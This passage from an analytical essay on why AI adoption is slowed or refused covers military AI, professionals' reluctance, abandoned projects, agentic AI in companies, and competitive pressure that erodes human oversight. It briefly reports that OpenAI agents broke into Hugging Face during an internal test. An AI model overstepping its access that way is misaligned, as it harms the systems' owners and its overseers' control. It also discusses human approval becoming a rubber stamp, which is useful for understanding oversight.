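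The AI Futures Project also argues that the only adopters that really matter are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. Laboratories can use their newest models internally with little regulation. If those models speed up AI research enough, the resulting systems could help overcome other obstacles, including slow bureaucracies. The claim about internal use is well supported, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test that needed nobody's approval. The claim about overcoming other obstacles is a forecast, and no AI system has yet ended any of the nine refusals by persuading a regulator.

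*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, accepts that institutions adopt AI slowly but argues that this is a fact about institutions and reveals little about AI. It also objects to comparing AI with electricity or personal computers, since smartphones and social media spread within years. This is a fair objection to the word "normal", but it matters less for deployment in hospitals or courts, where institutions decide whether to use AI.

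After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that many limits on AI lie outside the technology, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They declined to answer the AI Futures Project point by point because they thought the two sides were talking past each other. They also wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. If so, only evidence about deployment can test it. The 2026 cases support their thesis on driverless cars and medicine but offer little support on AI agents, which many businesses adopted before courts had settled who would pay for damage the agents caused.

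### Whether armed forces are an exception

Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis because of its secrecy and "unique dynamics". Sullivan (2026), a law professor at the US Military Academy, examines those dynamics in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*. War rewards even small advantages, so a commander who waits for better software may lose to one who does not. Taxpayers and civilians bear much of the harm from mistakes, and secrecy makes those mistakes hard for outsiders to find. In the example of the $3 million harm, an army's share would be close to zero.

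The law of war does little to offset this, because it weighs civilian harm one strike at a time. Sullivan reports that AI tools helped Israel go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. Over a full year, that pace would multiply the number of targets by:

100 × 365 ÷ 50 = 730

If each strike carried the same lawful risk to civilians as before, the total permitted harm would also be 730 times as high, even if the targeting software made no mistakes.

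The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 adds pressure from leadership to use AI. It treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than using AI with "imperfect alignment". Military exercises that use AI too little may have their funding reviewed.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by a former Army aviation officer, gives a very different picture of how quickly the US military changes. It uses autonomous drones as a case study to examine eight barriers: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, manufacturing, testing, fitting new equipment into units, and human oversight. The Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. The Replicator program was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous drones by August 2025 but delivered only hundreds. In 2024, during fighting with Houthi forces from Yemen,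 a US warship captain delayed an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat.

Steckler expects a total war with a country such as China to reduce most of these barriers. Political resistance would probably fade first, and the bureaucracy would speed up, as it has in Ukraine, which cut its approval time for new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. But the United States would still need time to build drone factories, replace Chinese parts and train units to use the new equipment. He also thinks that in the near term commanders will keep their authority to approve the use of force, which will limit how fast autonomous systems can act.

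The two accounts mostly concern different technologies. Sullivan's strongest examples are software that helps choose targets, while Steckler studies machines that someone has to build, launch and repair. Steckler himself reports that image recognition and then Claude raised the Maven targeting system's pace from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000. Armed forces therefore look like an exception for software, but much less so for autonomous drones.

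Slow military adoption may give civilians little protection. Most of the barriers Steckler describes exist because the organization has difficulty changing, and they delay a useful medical drone as readily as a dangerous weapon. Only testing and human oversight are meant to prevent harm, and he wants to modernize them rather than remove them.

### What decision-makers say holds them back

*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 people in the United States who worked in medicine, law, journalism or the public sector, or had studied those professions closely. Four things affected whether professionals used AI: their own experience, their opinion of the model, what might happen to them if it was wrong, and how it would affect others. A participant from medicine said that clinicians who carry expensive malpractice insurance do not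 want instructions from software unless someone else takes on the liability. Another participant said judges might avoid AI because a bad decision could hurt them in an election.

Journalists and lawyers used AI to search large sets of documents, but clinicians seldom used it to search patients' records. The interviews included only two participants from law and six from medicine, so they are useful for finding reasons but cannot show how common each reason is.

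In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organizations abandon AI systems, using 91 cases from a public database of AI incidents and a survey of 28 practitioners. The practitioners described 12 abandoned projects and five others that they thought their organizations should have abandoned. The reasons found in the database cases were very different from those the practitioners gave.

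| Reason | Public cases (91) | Practitioners' cases (17) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ethical concerns, such as bias or privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Problems in development, such as poor data | 23 | 14 |
| Lack of money, staff or computing power | 4 | 9 |
| Legal concerns | 37 | 1 |

The database collects harms and controversies, so it contains many ethical objections. Most of its abandoned systems (85%) had already been in use. Most of the practitioners' projects failed earlier and for more mundane reasons. The survey is small, but it suggests that many systems fail before a regulator or union has the chance to refuse them.

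Abandoned systems also often return. Chappidi and Singh had to exclude some public cases because the developer had changed a feature or moved the system elsewhere. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but later continued running them in Pittsburgh. A refusal by one city or agency may therefore only move the risk to another.

AI agents face similar obstacles inside companies. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about software engineering and rated each company from 0 to 5. At level 0, employees use AI only on their own initiative, and at level 5, agents maintain and rebuild software by themselves. Seven companies were at level 1, where the company provides AI assistants. Four were at level 2, where agents do specific tasks, and one was at level 3, where people direct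 several agents that share the work.

Four of the companies had more advanced experiments that they had not put into production. One had built a group of agents to assess safety risks, but it could not document the limits of their behavior, which safety work requires. Better engineering might solve that problem. Some companies also had a non-technical constraint, confidentiality, and would not send their data to an outside server however good the model was. People still checked the agents' work, which became harder as the agents produced more.

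The 12 companies may be more cautious than the AI laboratories. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has written about 90% of its own code. This fits the AI Futures Project's argument that a few aggressive adopters can be far ahead of everyone else.

### Rivalry and the pressure to hand over control

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy predicted this kind of pressure in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a 2015 survey of proposals for controlling very capable AI. They argued that autonomous systems would increasingly dominate high-stakes, competitive fields that require fast decisions. Trading software already bought and sold shares too quickly for a person to check each order. If one side gives its software more control and gains from it, its rivals have little choice but to do the same.

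The events of 2026 support their account of the pressure, especially in the military. The Pentagon's strategy openly treats AI adoption as a race, and when Anthropic kept two limits on Claude, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. The prediction that people will give up control has only partly come true. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and Steckler explains that people still outperform the available autonomous systems. The American and Chinese presidents agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, where a mistake would be worst and a fast machine might be most tempting.

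People can also lose control gradually while keeping the formal power to approve each action. Military reviewers may have only minutes for each target that AI suggests, and programmers with twice as many code changes to review increasingly approved them without comment. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Sotala and Yampolskiy, expect that a person who has to approve every action will usually become a rubber stamp, or that a less safe competitor without that step will win.

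One proposed safeguard is to monitor AI systems and stop them automatically when something goes wrong. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. This works well when a pause does little harm. An army under attack may not be able to pause, so rivalry is more dangerous in war than in finance.

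### Refusals that safety evidence can and cannot lift

California's DMV, insurers and the Pentagon's weapons reviewers object mainly to risk, and they have good reason to change their decisions if a company can show that the risk is small. The dockworkers object to losing their jobs, and more reliable cranes would threaten more of those jobs. Better performance also strengthens Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance.

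The right to a human decision also does not depend on accuracy. A participant from the legal field told Yu and Talwalkar that courts now receive risk scores where an expert might once have testified. A defense attorney can cross-examine an expert but not a score. As in the Loomis case, letting the defense examine how the software works might solve this problem, but a more accurate score would not. The equivalent remedy for dockworkers is guaranteed pay, and for surveillance it is a law that limits what the government may do.

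Some refusals combine both kinds of objection. Utah can loosen its supervision of AI prescribing as results come in, but no result will by itself give the software a medical license. One way to separate the objections is to ask the people refusing, before a trial begins, what result would change their minds. A medical board that names an error rate is raising a safety objection, while one that would reject the software at any error rate has another reason, which could be protecting doctors' incomes or a sincere belief that a person should be responsible for each patient.

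Even a refusal based on safety can last indefinitely if it prevents anyone from collecting the evidence that would end it. Waymo can still test on California's freeways with a specialist in the car, so it can show whether its repairs work. Insurers that exclude AI, by contrast, will not receive the claims they need to learn how to price AI coverage.
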